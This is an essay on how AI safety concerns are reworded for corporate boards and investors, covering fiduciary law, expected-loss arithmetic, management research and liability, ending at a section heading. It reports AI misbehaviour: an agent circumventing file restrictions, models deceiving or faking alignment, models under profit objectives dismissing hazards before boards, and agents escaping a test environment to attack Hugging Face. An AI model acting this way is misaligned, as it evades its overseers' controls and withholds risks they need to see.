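# How AI Safety Arguments Are Put to Boards and Investors, and What Survives

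## Who decides at an AI company, and how to test a reworded safety argument

The business case for AI safety is the argument that a company developing AI should spend money or time on preventing harm because that harm would also damage the company. Safety researchers, lawyers, analysts and some executives make this case to directors and investors, who control the money and think in terms of lawsuits, reputation, regulation, disclosure and corporate purpose. They have to restate a danger to the public as a cost, a duty or a goal that a board or investor already recognises. This restatement is a translation, and the terms the speaker chooses for it, such as liability or regulatory risk, are its framing.

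In 2026, for example, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public, the investment research firm Morningstar interviewed Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at its subsidiary PitchBook. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Morningstar asked him what the frequent news about AI models "going rogue" meant for investors. Rolfes called the investment risk real, but described it as "an operational risk that gets larger as agents receive more autonomy" rather than the "science-fiction" version. (Agents are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by writing code or operating a computer.) He said the risk could affect investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers.

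Every item on that list is a loss to Anthropic. People injured by a misbehaving agent count only insofar as they can sue, press for regulation or stop buying. Rolfes advises investors, and the translation is useful for that purpose because it turns a worry many of them would dismiss into questions about safety incidents, testing and monitoring. But Rolfes also told investors in the same answer to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Safeguards cost money too, so an argument for safety based on cost can also be used against them.

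Anthropic's own share prospectus was blunter. It warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Even so, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company wanted to sound as much like a normal one as possible.

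### The dangers behind the wording

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. Malicious use, or misuse, means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, for example by committing fraud, launching a cyberattack or working on a biological weapon. Several companies decided to add safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

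Malfunctions range from wrong answers to loss of control, in which a system acts outside its operators' control. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists behaviours that worry researchers, including models deceiving or manipulating people, pretending to have adopted the aims their developers tried to train into them, and copying themselves when nobody intended it. Testing may give less protection than a director assumes, because Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

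Either kind of failure can hurt people who neither built the system nor bought it. Economists call such a cost an externality, because it falls outside the accounts of whoever caused it. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *AI Safety*, a memo to boards from the law firm Skadden, give the example of a supply-management tool that malfunctions and disrupts supply chains far beyond the company that installed it. The memo itself rewords the safety argument for boards, opening with the "reputational, financial and legal risk" that companies run, but it still includes harm to individuals and to the wider economy among the things directors should understand.

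Here, "catastrophic risk" means the chance of harm far larger than the company that causes it could pay for. A pandemic that began with a model's advice would be catastrophic in this sense, while a leaked customer database seldom is, even when it is very expensive. Felstead uses the phrase for a family of problems (security, misuse and control), but size matters more than type when persuading a board.

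### Boards, executives and investors

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the board of directors manages a company's business or directs the people who do. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists long-term business plans and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Executives run the company day to day. They decide how much computing power the safety team gets, whether a model is ready to ship and, often, which problems the directors hear about. Investors supply capital, elect directors, vote on some major transactions and can sell their shares, but they do not ordinarily vote on release dates. Anyone proposing a large safety programme therefore has to persuade executives and then directors. Investors affect the programme indirectly, through the directors they elect and the price they will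 pay for shares.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and read critically what management gives them, though Delaware courts step in only when directors are grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests they serve. Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's main business court, the Court of Chancery, gave the standard view in a speech to corporate lawyers and scholars, *Back to Basics* (Will, 2026). Will said the interests of employees, customers and the community "can be a means, but not an end", because a board that could defend any decision by pointing to one group or another "becomes accountable to no one".

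At an ordinary corporation, then, a director who wants to spend shareholders' money on protecting strangers needs to explain how shareholders benefit, at least in the long run, so translating a safety argument into business terms helps justify the spending as well as sell it. However, the Delaware guide states that a director may not cause the company to break the law to make a profit, so a safety measure required by statute needs no business case.

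The account does not have to be very good, because under the business judgment rule courts don't second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest, even if the decision turns out badly or the judge would have chosen differently. Will defends the rule on the grounds that directors who faced a lawsuit over every failed bet would stop making bets. The rule protects a board whether it approves an expensive safety precaution on a debatable forecast of its benefits or studies the same forecast and declines. Executives who say fiduciary duty forbids the spending are therefore usually wrong, as are campaigners who say it compels the spending.

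Some AI companies have changed their directors' legal duty by organizing as public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors, under the Delaware Code's chapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is one, and its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery confirmed, in a dispute over the lender MPower Financing, that directors of such a company need not seek the highest price for shareholders even when control of the company changes hands. Greco and Guarnera explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) that the statute also protects almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors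 strike. Directors of these companies may therefore treat harm to outsiders as a reason in its own right, but they have wide freedom to decide how much weight to give it.

OpenAI went further on paper. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a commitment that directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation will consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. A business case is formally irrelevant to those issues, though it may still persuade the executives who prepare them for the directors.

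Voting power also matters. Dual-class shares give some holders, usually founders, more votes than their economic stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes an extreme form in which a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Each share sold to the public carries one vote, and a further class, held mainly by business partners, carries a financial stake but ordinarily no vote. Oreskovic reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) that Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock when the company went public. A pension fund fully convinced by a safety argument could therefore be outvoted, and selling its shares may be the only way left for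 it to act.

### The business case, premise by premise

Most translations share a common skeleton, whatever their framing:

1. The measure reduces the chance or the size of some harm.
2. The harm, if it happened, would cost the company money.
3. The saving the company can expect is larger than the cost of the measure.
4. So the company should adopt the measure.

The claim that the measure reduces a harm is technical, and rewording it does not make it easier to establish. A board that hears a safety problem described as operational risk may expect the kind of evidence it gets about factory accidents or payment fraud, such as years of loss records, but little evidence of that kind exists for loss of control.

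Whether a harm would cost the AI company money depends on who bears the damage. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model of this. One developer sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The developer first decides how much to spend on making the AI model safer, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while in the basic version of the mathematical model the developer pays nothing. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. But it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because the firms keep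 part of the gain.

Tsoy's result is good evidence that the business case can work without goodwill, and even without direct liability. But it covers only lower-impact errors, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The exclusion matters because the developer's motive in the model depends on what its customers will pay, and a travel agency will not pay extra to prevent a disaster that it would neither cause nor be held responsible for.

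Comparing savings with costs requires counting everything the company gives up, and the largest item may not be on the safety team's budget. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that for many AI firms the most pressing threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, since large liability claims are rare and uncertain. If a $5 million test delays a release by two months, the ground lost to competitors may matter more to the company than the $5 million. Felstead accepts that customers or the fear of regulation may create some profit motive for safe AI, but thinks that racing distorts the calculation.

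Restraint can sometimes look profitable. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the public because it considered the model too dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called this unusual for a company worth around $380 billion and preparing to go public, but wrote that it "could pay off in the long run". By November the stock market offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Revenue for the first nine months of the year had risen from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion, which is enough to explain the higher valuation. Nobody can observe what the company would have been worth had it released the model, so the increase should not be credited to restraint.

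The step from premises to conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing cheaper would protect shareholders equally well. If there is a cheaper alternative, the measure may be a poor choice for them even though it saves more than it costs. Many of the errors in rewording safety arguments occur at this step.

### Four tests for a translation

Supporters of the business case can fairly say that nobody has to change their ethics to accept it. It gives directors reasons they are allowed to act on, and it can persuade them in a single meeting. Four tests help to show whether it also preserves the original safety concern. They can be applied to a case in which a safety team wants to delay a new agent for three months because, during trials, it got around restrictions on which files it could open.

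A reworded argument passes the same-action test if someone convinced by it alone would do what the original concern called for. Suppose the team tells the company's lawyers that the agent creates a liability problem. The lawyers agree, write a contract that moves responsibility onto customers, buy an insurance policy and clear the agent for release on the planned date. They have solved the liability problem, but the agent still opens files it should not, so the argument fails the test.

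The scale test is whether the effort that the argument supports grows with the harm. Many companies keep a register that scores each risk by what it would cost them, say from one to five, with five meaning that the company would fail. If one fault in the agent could kill two hundred people and another could kill two million, and either could bankrupt the company, both score five. If preventing the larger disaster costs ten times as much, the team can't use the register to justify the extra money, and a thrifty board would fund the cheaper fix.

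An argument is stable if it keeps recommending the measure when circumstances change but the danger does not. Suppose the company agrees to monitor its agents because legislators are about to fine companies that fail to. If the bill then dies in committee and the finance director asks why the company is still paying for monitoring, the people who argued from the fine have no answer. A sound argument should still respond to evidence about the danger itself. If a year of trials shows that the agent now respects its restrictions, the argument should stop recommending the delay.

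The enforcement test is whether somebody has the power, the information and a reason to hold the company to a safety measure when it would rather drop it. A chief executive may sincerely promise investors during a funding round that outside experts will test every model. If that promise exists only on a slide, the next chief executive can abandon it, and investors can do little but sell. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has the authority to halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. That authority passes the test on power and information, but whether the committee's members would have enough reason to use it against a profitable product depends on who they are.

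An argument can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. "This could kill people, so do not release it" is the original concern, so it keeps the same action, scale and stability, but usually nobody can enforce it. A regulator can enforce a statutory fine, but a fine with a fixed maximum gives the company no more reason to prevent a huge disaster than a large one. A reworded argument that fails a test can still be useful. Fear of a lawsuit, for example, can lead a company to install good monitoring and keep it for as long as the fear lasts.

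### A worked example

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. It is worth $900 billion, close to the $965 billion that Rolfes (2026), in the PitchBook note *Anthropic*, said Anthropic's prospectus would have to justify. Its safety team proposes a measure that would cost $2 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

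An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Cutting the annual probability of a $10 trillion loss by 1 in 1,000 is therefore worth $10 billion a year to society as a whole, five times the $2 billion cost. Shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares, $900 billion, so the same cut saves them at most $0.9 billion a year. That is less than half the cost, so on the business case the board should turn the measure down.

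Now suppose that the same $2 billion a year would instead cut the chance of a much smaller accident from 20% to 10%, and that the company would have to pay for all $40 billion of the damage. The expected saving is a tenth of $40 billion, or $4 billion, so the board should accept.

| | Disaster | Smaller accident |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | $10 trillion | $40 billion |
| Yearly chance, without and with the measure | 0.2% and 0.1% | 20% and 10% |
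| Expected yearly gain to society, before cost | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Most that shareholders can expect to save | $0.9 billion | $4 billion |
| Yearly cost of the measure | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Best net result for shareholders | –$1.1 billion | +$2 billion |

The board accepts the measure that helps society less and rejects the one that helps it more. In symbols, let *H* be the harm, *V* the value of the company, *d* the reduction in yearly probability and *c* the yearly cost. Society gains if *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, but shareholders gain only if *d* times the smaller of *H* and *V* is greater than *c*. The two conditions are the same as long as the company could pay for the whole harm and would have to. Once the harm exceeds the company's value, the conditions differ, and the gap between society's benefit and shareholders' benefit grows with every further dollar of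 harm.

The result comes mostly from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than their investment. If the harm were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the gain to society would be ten times as large, but the shareholders' saving would still be $0.9 billion. Even a measure that removed the risk altogether would save them no more than $1.8 billion a year, which is less than it costs. The business case breaks even only at a company value of $2 trillion. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion at its stock market offering would fall short of that, while the $2 trillion target that Rolfes says the press had reported would just reach it. A decision about a $10 trillion danger to other people can therefore depend on the company's share price, which is a failure of stability as well as of scale.

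The $0.9 billion figure is also a ceiling, because it assumes that the disaster would wipe out the company, and that courts, customers or governments would survive to impose that loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models rivals racing to build highly capable AI, argues that a penalty due only after an existential disaster deters nobody, because no one would be alive to pay it. The paper proposes that companies post capital in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. That would put a cost on the company's books before any harm occurred, so the business case could include it.

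The favourable answer for the smaller accident assumes that the company pays for the damage. If it paid less than half of the $40 billion, because victims could not prove what caused the damage or a contract made someone else pay, the saving would drop below $2 billion and the board should refuse here too. Scholars of liability have long studied "judgment-proof" companies, which cannot pay for the damage they cause. A solvent company that nobody can successfully sue has much the same incentives.

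The example also assumes that the probabilities are known. An accident with a 20% yearly chance happens about once every five years, so a board can check the safety team's estimates against experience. At 2 in 1,000, the average wait is 500 years, so a director cannot tell from the record whether the measure halves the risk. A director who doubts that it does might reasonably put the saving to shareholders well below $0.9 billion and, by the same reasoning, the gain to society well below $10 billion.

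Benefits and costs unrelated to the size of the disaster could also change the verdict. Shareholders would break even on the disaster measure if it won over enough cautious customers to bring in an extra $1.1 billion of profit a year, but their loss would grow if it delayed a major product. The calculation also assumes that each shareholder owns only this company. A diversified owner, such as a pension fund with shares in nearly every listed company, would bear part of the damage elsewhere in its portfolio and might want the measure. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to have directors serve investors of that kind, and the court thought the case for such a change "far from clear".

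The hypothetical board could still spend the $2 billion despite this arithmetic. At an ordinary corporation, the business judgment rule would protect directors who approved the measure because they believed in good faith that the estimate left out some long-run benefit to shareholders. At a public benefit corporation, directors could approve it for the sake of the people outside the company who would otherwise bear most of the $10 trillion.

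## What studies of managers show about business language and moral language

Someone still has to persuade the directors to use that freedom. The usual advice is to talk about money, on the theory that executives and directors respond to little else. Management researchers call this kind of persuasion "issue selling". Dutton and Ashford (1993), in *Selling Issues to Top Management*, used the term for whatever employees do to make others notice an issue and understand it in a particular way. They focused on middle managers, two or three levels below the chief executive, who compete for top management's limited attention. The paper offers propositions but does not test them.

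Much of the later evidence concerns managers' attempts to persuade. For a 2001 study, researchers asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe times they had tried to draw top managers' attention to something that could affect the hospital. *Issue Selling in the Organization*, a summary of the study in MIT Sloan Management Review, places such attempts, called issue selling, at the earliest stage of change.

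A request can win approval and still fail later. Suppose a safety team asks for outside experts to test each new model, with time to fix whatever they find. The executives agree and hire the experts but keep the release date, so nobody has time to act on the results. A study that measures only approval would count this request as a success, so it can't show which framing protects the public better.

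### What wins approval

In *Individual Environmental Initiative*, Andersson and Bateman (2000) surveyed and interviewed 132 "environmental champions" in American businesses, people who had pressed their employers to act on an environmental problem. They divided a champion's work into identifying a problem, packaging it and selling it. Successful champions put more effort into watching for environmental developments, framed and presented their issues in particular ways, and used several tactics to influence colleagues. The success of some of these behaviours depended on how strong the company's environmental outlook already was, so an appeal that works at one company may fail at another.

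The champions volunteered for the study and described their own campaigns. People who had failed and given up were probably less likely to volunteer, and those who succeeded may not know which part of their pitch worked.

Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) compared economic and moral language directly in *The money or the morals*. Earlier research had found that employees thought economic language was the best way to win managers over to a social cause. The 2019 paper reported three workplace surveys and one experiment using short written scenarios. The causes included protecting the environment, expanding health care and curbing poverty, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where two of the researchers worked. In slides on an early version of the research, Mayer (2016) said the team asked employees which arguments they had used and asked managers how effective the appeal had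 been, which is a better measure than employees' ratings of their own success.

Moral language was the most influential, especially when employees connected it with the organisation's own values or mission. That connection may explain much of the effect. Across the five studies in the early version, Mayer reported that the business case had no effect, the moral case worked only some of the time, and the moral case was most persuasive when it fitted the mission. At an AI company that has promised to develop the technology responsibly, the equivalent would be "releasing this agent breaks our promise" rather than "releasing this agent is wrong".

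Mayer and colleagues also found that the combination worked because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing, not because it inspired them to help others. Guilt may be enough to win approval, but it may not lead to an adequate measure, since a manager might relieve it just as easily with a small gesture.

The surveys can't show that the wording caused the success. Employees who know that their manager cares about poverty may feel free to use moral language, and might have succeeded with any argument. Employees may also be more likely to make a business case when they are asking for something expensive, which would make business language look less effective than it is. The scenario experiment avoids both problems because the researchers chose the wording, but the managers were reading about an imaginary company and made no real spending decisions. Still, the results count against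 the assumption that moral language puts managers off.

Schifeling and Etzion (2024) suggest in *The business case for sustainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, that employees keep making the business case because they overestimate how much everyone else cares about profit. They also allow that the survey results may have another explanation, that experienced insiders know their own organisations and use business language because it works there. They write that a business case would be necessary at a company that pursued only profit, but they think few companies do, because most have several goals and rival factions.

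A good business case isn't enough either. In 2009 the consulting firm McKinsey identified $1.2 trillion of profitable energy-saving measures that businesses had not yet taken up. Schifeling and Etzion point out that if profit were enough to produce action, businesses would already have adopted these measures.

In *Advancing Reform*, Schifeling and Soderstrom studied Climate Corps, a programme through which the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund places graduate students inside companies and other organisations to work on energy projects. By 2016 the programme had run more than 764 projects at 394 organisations. They draw on earlier research that found many attempts at issue selling fail because they lack a viable solution. A safety team with a costed plan for a particular test may therefore gain more from the plan than from choosing between moral and economic words.

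Schifeling and Soderstrom argue, though, that when an organisation has already embraced an issue, its reformers have more resources but less room to redefine what the issue requires, because the organisation has established ways of dealing with it. Managers at an AI company with a settled testing procedure might readily fund more tests of the same kind but find it hard to accept that they are testing for the wrong thing.

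### Ten years at five Australian companies

Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg, Australian management professors, studied what happened after companies had accepted a concern. They followed five large corporations operating in Australia, in banking, manufacturing, insurance, media and energy, from 2005 to 2015. All five were leaders in publicly promoting their engagement with climate change. Wright and Nyberg published the study as *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017) and describe it in *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (LSE Business Review, 2018). They call the process "translation" and divide it into three phases.

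In the first, which they call framing, senior executives presented climate change as a strategic business issue that their companies could help to solve. They spoke of innovation, opportunity, leadership and win-win outcomes, and avoided "doom and gloom", regulation and sacrifice. The global sustainability manager of one industrial conglomerate said, "We're eliminating the false choice between great economics and the environment." By the standard of issue selling, this succeeded because senior executives had adopted the issue as their own, but the version they adopted already left out the possibility of sacrifice. Some stakeholders and customers thought the efforts were insincere, while others thought they didn't make enough money.

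In the second phase, localizing, managers put the speeches into practice by improving energy efficiency, launching "green" products and services, and running programmes to change the company's culture. They also devised internal measures to prove the business case, including energy savings, employee satisfaction, sales of green products and carbon pricing. The programme's defenders could show these to a sceptical finance director, but most measured benefits to the company, so a bank could have cut its electricity bill, pleased its staff and sold more green products while continuing to lend to coal mines.

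Criticism continued from shareholders, other managers, the media and politicians. In the third phase, normalizing, the companies scaled back their climate initiatives and put market concerns first. Some did so when their fortunes declined and new chief executives promised to go "back to basics". Others did so when politicians dismantled climate legislation or when new opportunities appeared to make money from fossil fuels. Other companies diluted their climate work within broader, vaguer programmes on "sustainability" or "resilience". A senior manager at an insurance company described the climate work as "a nice thing to have in good times".

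None of those triggers was evidence that climate change had become less dangerous. The stability test is meant to detect this kind of retreat. Schifeling and Etzion describe the same weakness in general terms. They say that if an initiative is justified by a business case, and a recession or a fall in sales means it no longer makes financial sense, the rational response is to drop it.

It is harder to tell whether business framing caused the retreat. Wright and Nyberg had no matched group of companies that had justified the same programmes morally, and a moral commitment might also have given way when a new chief executive arrived and profits fell. The companies they studied were publicly enthusiastic at the start, so they had more room to retreat than to advance. The study's strength is that it follows the same companies for ten years, long enough to show them retreating from a concern that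 senior executives had publicly adopted.

Schifeling and Etzion suggest a more hopeful possibility, that a business case can protect a new reform until the company has public targets and reporting standards to meet. After that, a proposal may only need to be feasible and help meet the target, rather than be profitable in its own right. They give no guarantee that this lasts. Under pressure from Republican politicians, large American asset managers, including JPMorgan and State Street, withdrew from the climate investor coalition Climate Action 100+. Targets may lead a company to keep acting on a concern regardless of the original justification, but somebody still has to stop the company from abandoning the targets.

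### When the people concerned hear the argument

People other than managers also hear business cases. In research published in 2023, the psychologists Oriane Georgeac and Aneeta Rattan studied how people from underrepresented groups react when a prospective employer explains why it values diversity. The participants included LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and technology, and Black students. Some read a statement that gave a business case, for instance that diverse teams perform better, and others read one that appealed to fairness. Those who read the business case expected to feel less of a sense of belonging at the company, partly because it made them worry about being treated as representatives of their group.

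The managers who write such statements may have chosen the business case to win approval for a diversity programme, and it may do that. But if the programme is meant to make people feel that they belong, this justification can undermine that aim even when the company carries out every measure it promised. The participants were reacting to statements from possible employers, so the research measured first impressions and doesn't show how they would have felt after a year in the job.

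Making the business case can also trouble the people who make it. Schifeling and Etzion cite the management scholar Sarah Kaplan's warning that employees may face moral struggles when they feel obliged to justify social action by its profits, and they argue that putting deeply held values in economic terms makes advocates seem less authentic. A safety researcher who joined an AI company to prevent a disaster might win a budget by presenting the work as brand protection, but then find the job harder to believe in. This is plausible, though none of the diversity studies tested it.

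### Ethics staff at technology companies

Evidence from technology companies consists mainly of interviews. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that these employees had to work within their industry's beliefs that talented engineers can be trusted to make good decisions, that technology can solve most problems, and that the market decides what is worth doing. Ethics owners could advance a concern more easily by proposing a tool or a checklist than by arguing for giving up a profitable product, which limited what they could ask for.

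Sanna Ali and co-authors reported similar difficulties in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The companies had ethics policies, but these often had little connection with what product teams did. Product launches took priority. Companies rewarded whatever they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, so a manager who had agreed to a change might no longer be in charge when it was due. Employees who raised concerns took personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

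Both studies chose people with direct experience of the problem, and neither compared business framings with moral ones. Ethics workers are also likely to remember the recommendations a company ignored better than those it quietly followed. Even so, the interviews show that incentives cause content to be lost, largely regardless of wording. If a team's bonus depends on the launch date, a persuasive memo changes the team's opinion but not its incentive to launch on time.

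Published research gives a rough picture of what AI companies do once they have accepted safety as part of their business. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly focused on work before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects in everyday use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

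Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap largely to commercial incentives, because companies have reason not to publicise harm that their products are causing. But the universities' figure was only 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Published papers also leave out whatever the companies study in private. And the pattern doesn't fit the idea that business interests displace research on the gravest dangers first, because much of the work on catastrophic risk takes place in testing and training before release, while some of the neglected subjects, such as medical errors, are closer to ordinary product liability.

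### A profit objective for language models

An experiment with AI models can change one sentence and hold everything else fixed, which is nearly impossible in a real company. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight language models in the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document and reported whether the matter needed the board's attention. The documents described a rise in quarterly workplace accidents from one to two to four, a cluster of near-accidents on the night shift, and a chemical on the borderline between two hazard classes. In every document, one of the company's experts offered a reassuring explanation.

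In the control condition, the models received no objective. In the main condition, they were told that their primary objective was to maximize the company's profitability, and that they would be judged on whether they avoided both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. A third version added that raising an issue disrupts operations and that failing to raise one can leave hazards undetected. No version included an instruction to play down risks. Each combination of model, document and condition was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. Three language models, including one of the eight being tested, then judged the answers.

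| | No objective | Profit objective | Profit objective, with costs on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Change in the share of answers that accepted the reassurance | – | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Recognised the risk, then used financial reasons to dismiss it | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk in every condition, but the profit objective changed how the models used financial arguments. Without an objective, 56.0% of the reasoning used profitability to support telling the board, for example by noting that a lawsuit would cost far more than an investigation. With the profit objective, that share fell to 46.1%, while the share that used the objective to justify dismissing the concern rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

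In a further test with four models, So removed the warning about raising routine matters, in case it had caused the effect. The profit objective still increased the share of reassured answers by 8.3 points. Growth and efficiency objectives each increased it by 9.7 points, and even "sound business judgment" increased it by 7.2. A safety objective alone made almost no difference. An objective that combined profit with safety increased the share by 6.4 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether adding safety to a profit objective helps.

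According to So, the contrast between profit and safety is evidence that the models weren't simply following instructions, because if they had been, an equally forceful safety objective should have moved them the other way. Another possible explanation is that developers train models to be cautious, so a model may already behave as if safety were one of its objectives, and stating that objective would change little.

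The effect appeared only where the evidence was ambiguous. When a hazard was obvious, such as an immediate fire danger, every model raised it regardless of the objective. Ambiguous documents have no agreed right answer, so the models may have been right to dismiss some of the concerns. Two models, OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, shifted by more than 15 points under the main profit objective, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly changed. With only eight models, the main result fell slightly outside the usual threshold for statistical significance in one of the analyses. All eight models date from 2025. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift shrank from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer.

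The experiment matters to boards because AI that sorts a company's internal reports may determine what directors hear. A board can approve a sound rule about which safety problems should reach it and never learn that an assistant with a profit objective is passing on fewer of them. The experiment is not evidence about how human directors think.

### From climate and diversity to catastrophic AI risk

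Some of this evidence applies fairly well to AI companies. They also face changes of chief executive, budget cuts and changes in the law, so a safety programme that depends on favourable conditions can end up like the Australian climate programmes. Other results depend on features that catastrophic AI risk lacks.

Cutting emissions does some good at almost any scale, so a business case that produces only modest steps is worth having. A partial AI safeguard may be worth much less. If a company monitors only some of the computers on which an agent can run, and the agent can move to the others, the monitoring may hardly reduce the danger. Many climate measures also save money directly. A more efficient building, for example, has a lower electricity bill the next year. Delaying a model's release offers no comparable saving, and a failed business case for delay would not prove that managers had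 ignored an easy profit.

The findings on moral language don't show whether managers respond more strongly to larger harms. Mayer and colleagues studied causes such as poverty, where people are already suffering and managers can picture them. A disaster with a yearly chance of 2 in 1,000 has no victims yet. Managers might feel no guilt about it, or they might feel about as much guilt for two hundred possible deaths as for two million. Until someone tests this, good results for moral language on social causes don't show that it would win an adequate response to a catastrophic danger.

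The audience also differs. These studies mostly concern employees trying to persuade managers, while large decisions about AI safety can involve directors with a fiduciary duty and investors who want a return. A moral appeal might persuade an individual director, but the board of an ordinary corporation might still need a business reason to record in its minutes. The participants in the diversity research were potential hires, who could work elsewhere if the company's reasons put them off. Most people whom an AI disaster would harm will never read the developer's reasons for its safety policy, and they can't respond by turning down a job there.

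Time may be the largest difference between the Australian companies and AI companies. The Australian companies took up to ten years to go from announcing climate leadership to winding it back, which gave critics time to notice and governments time to respond. An AI company can release several models in a year. If it drops a safeguard shortly before releasing the model that needed it, restoring it the following year may be too late.

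## Liability: damages, company size and insurance

Nobody could make the Australian companies keep their climate programmes after a new chief executive lost interest. A company can't cancel a lawsuit in the same way, because the injured person decides whether to bring it and a court decides how it ends. Safety staff who warn a board about legal liability therefore start with an advantage on enforcement. Their argument has five premises:

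1. Somebody can trace the harm to the company.
2. A court will hold the company responsible.
3. The damages will match the harm.
4. The company can pay them.
5. The payment will come soon enough to matter to the people deciding now.

If all five are true, harm to outsiders becomes a cost to shareholders, and a board that cares only about money should buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But partial failures compound quickly. Suppose victims can trace 70% of the harm to the company, win half of their cases and recover 60% of their losses when they win. The company then expects to pay 21 cents for each dollar of harm, so it would reject a precaution that saved the public four dollars for every dollar spent.

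### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an attack that the company's AI agents had carried out in July. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

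California Attorney General Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its experiments. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also makes the economist's argument about externalities, that businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

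Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants (OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its public benefit corporation), the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations. Xinhua's list of remedies does not include damages for Hugging Face.

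OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. In early December the case was still at its opening stage, and Bonta's claims remained allegations.

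### Tracing the harm and proving fault

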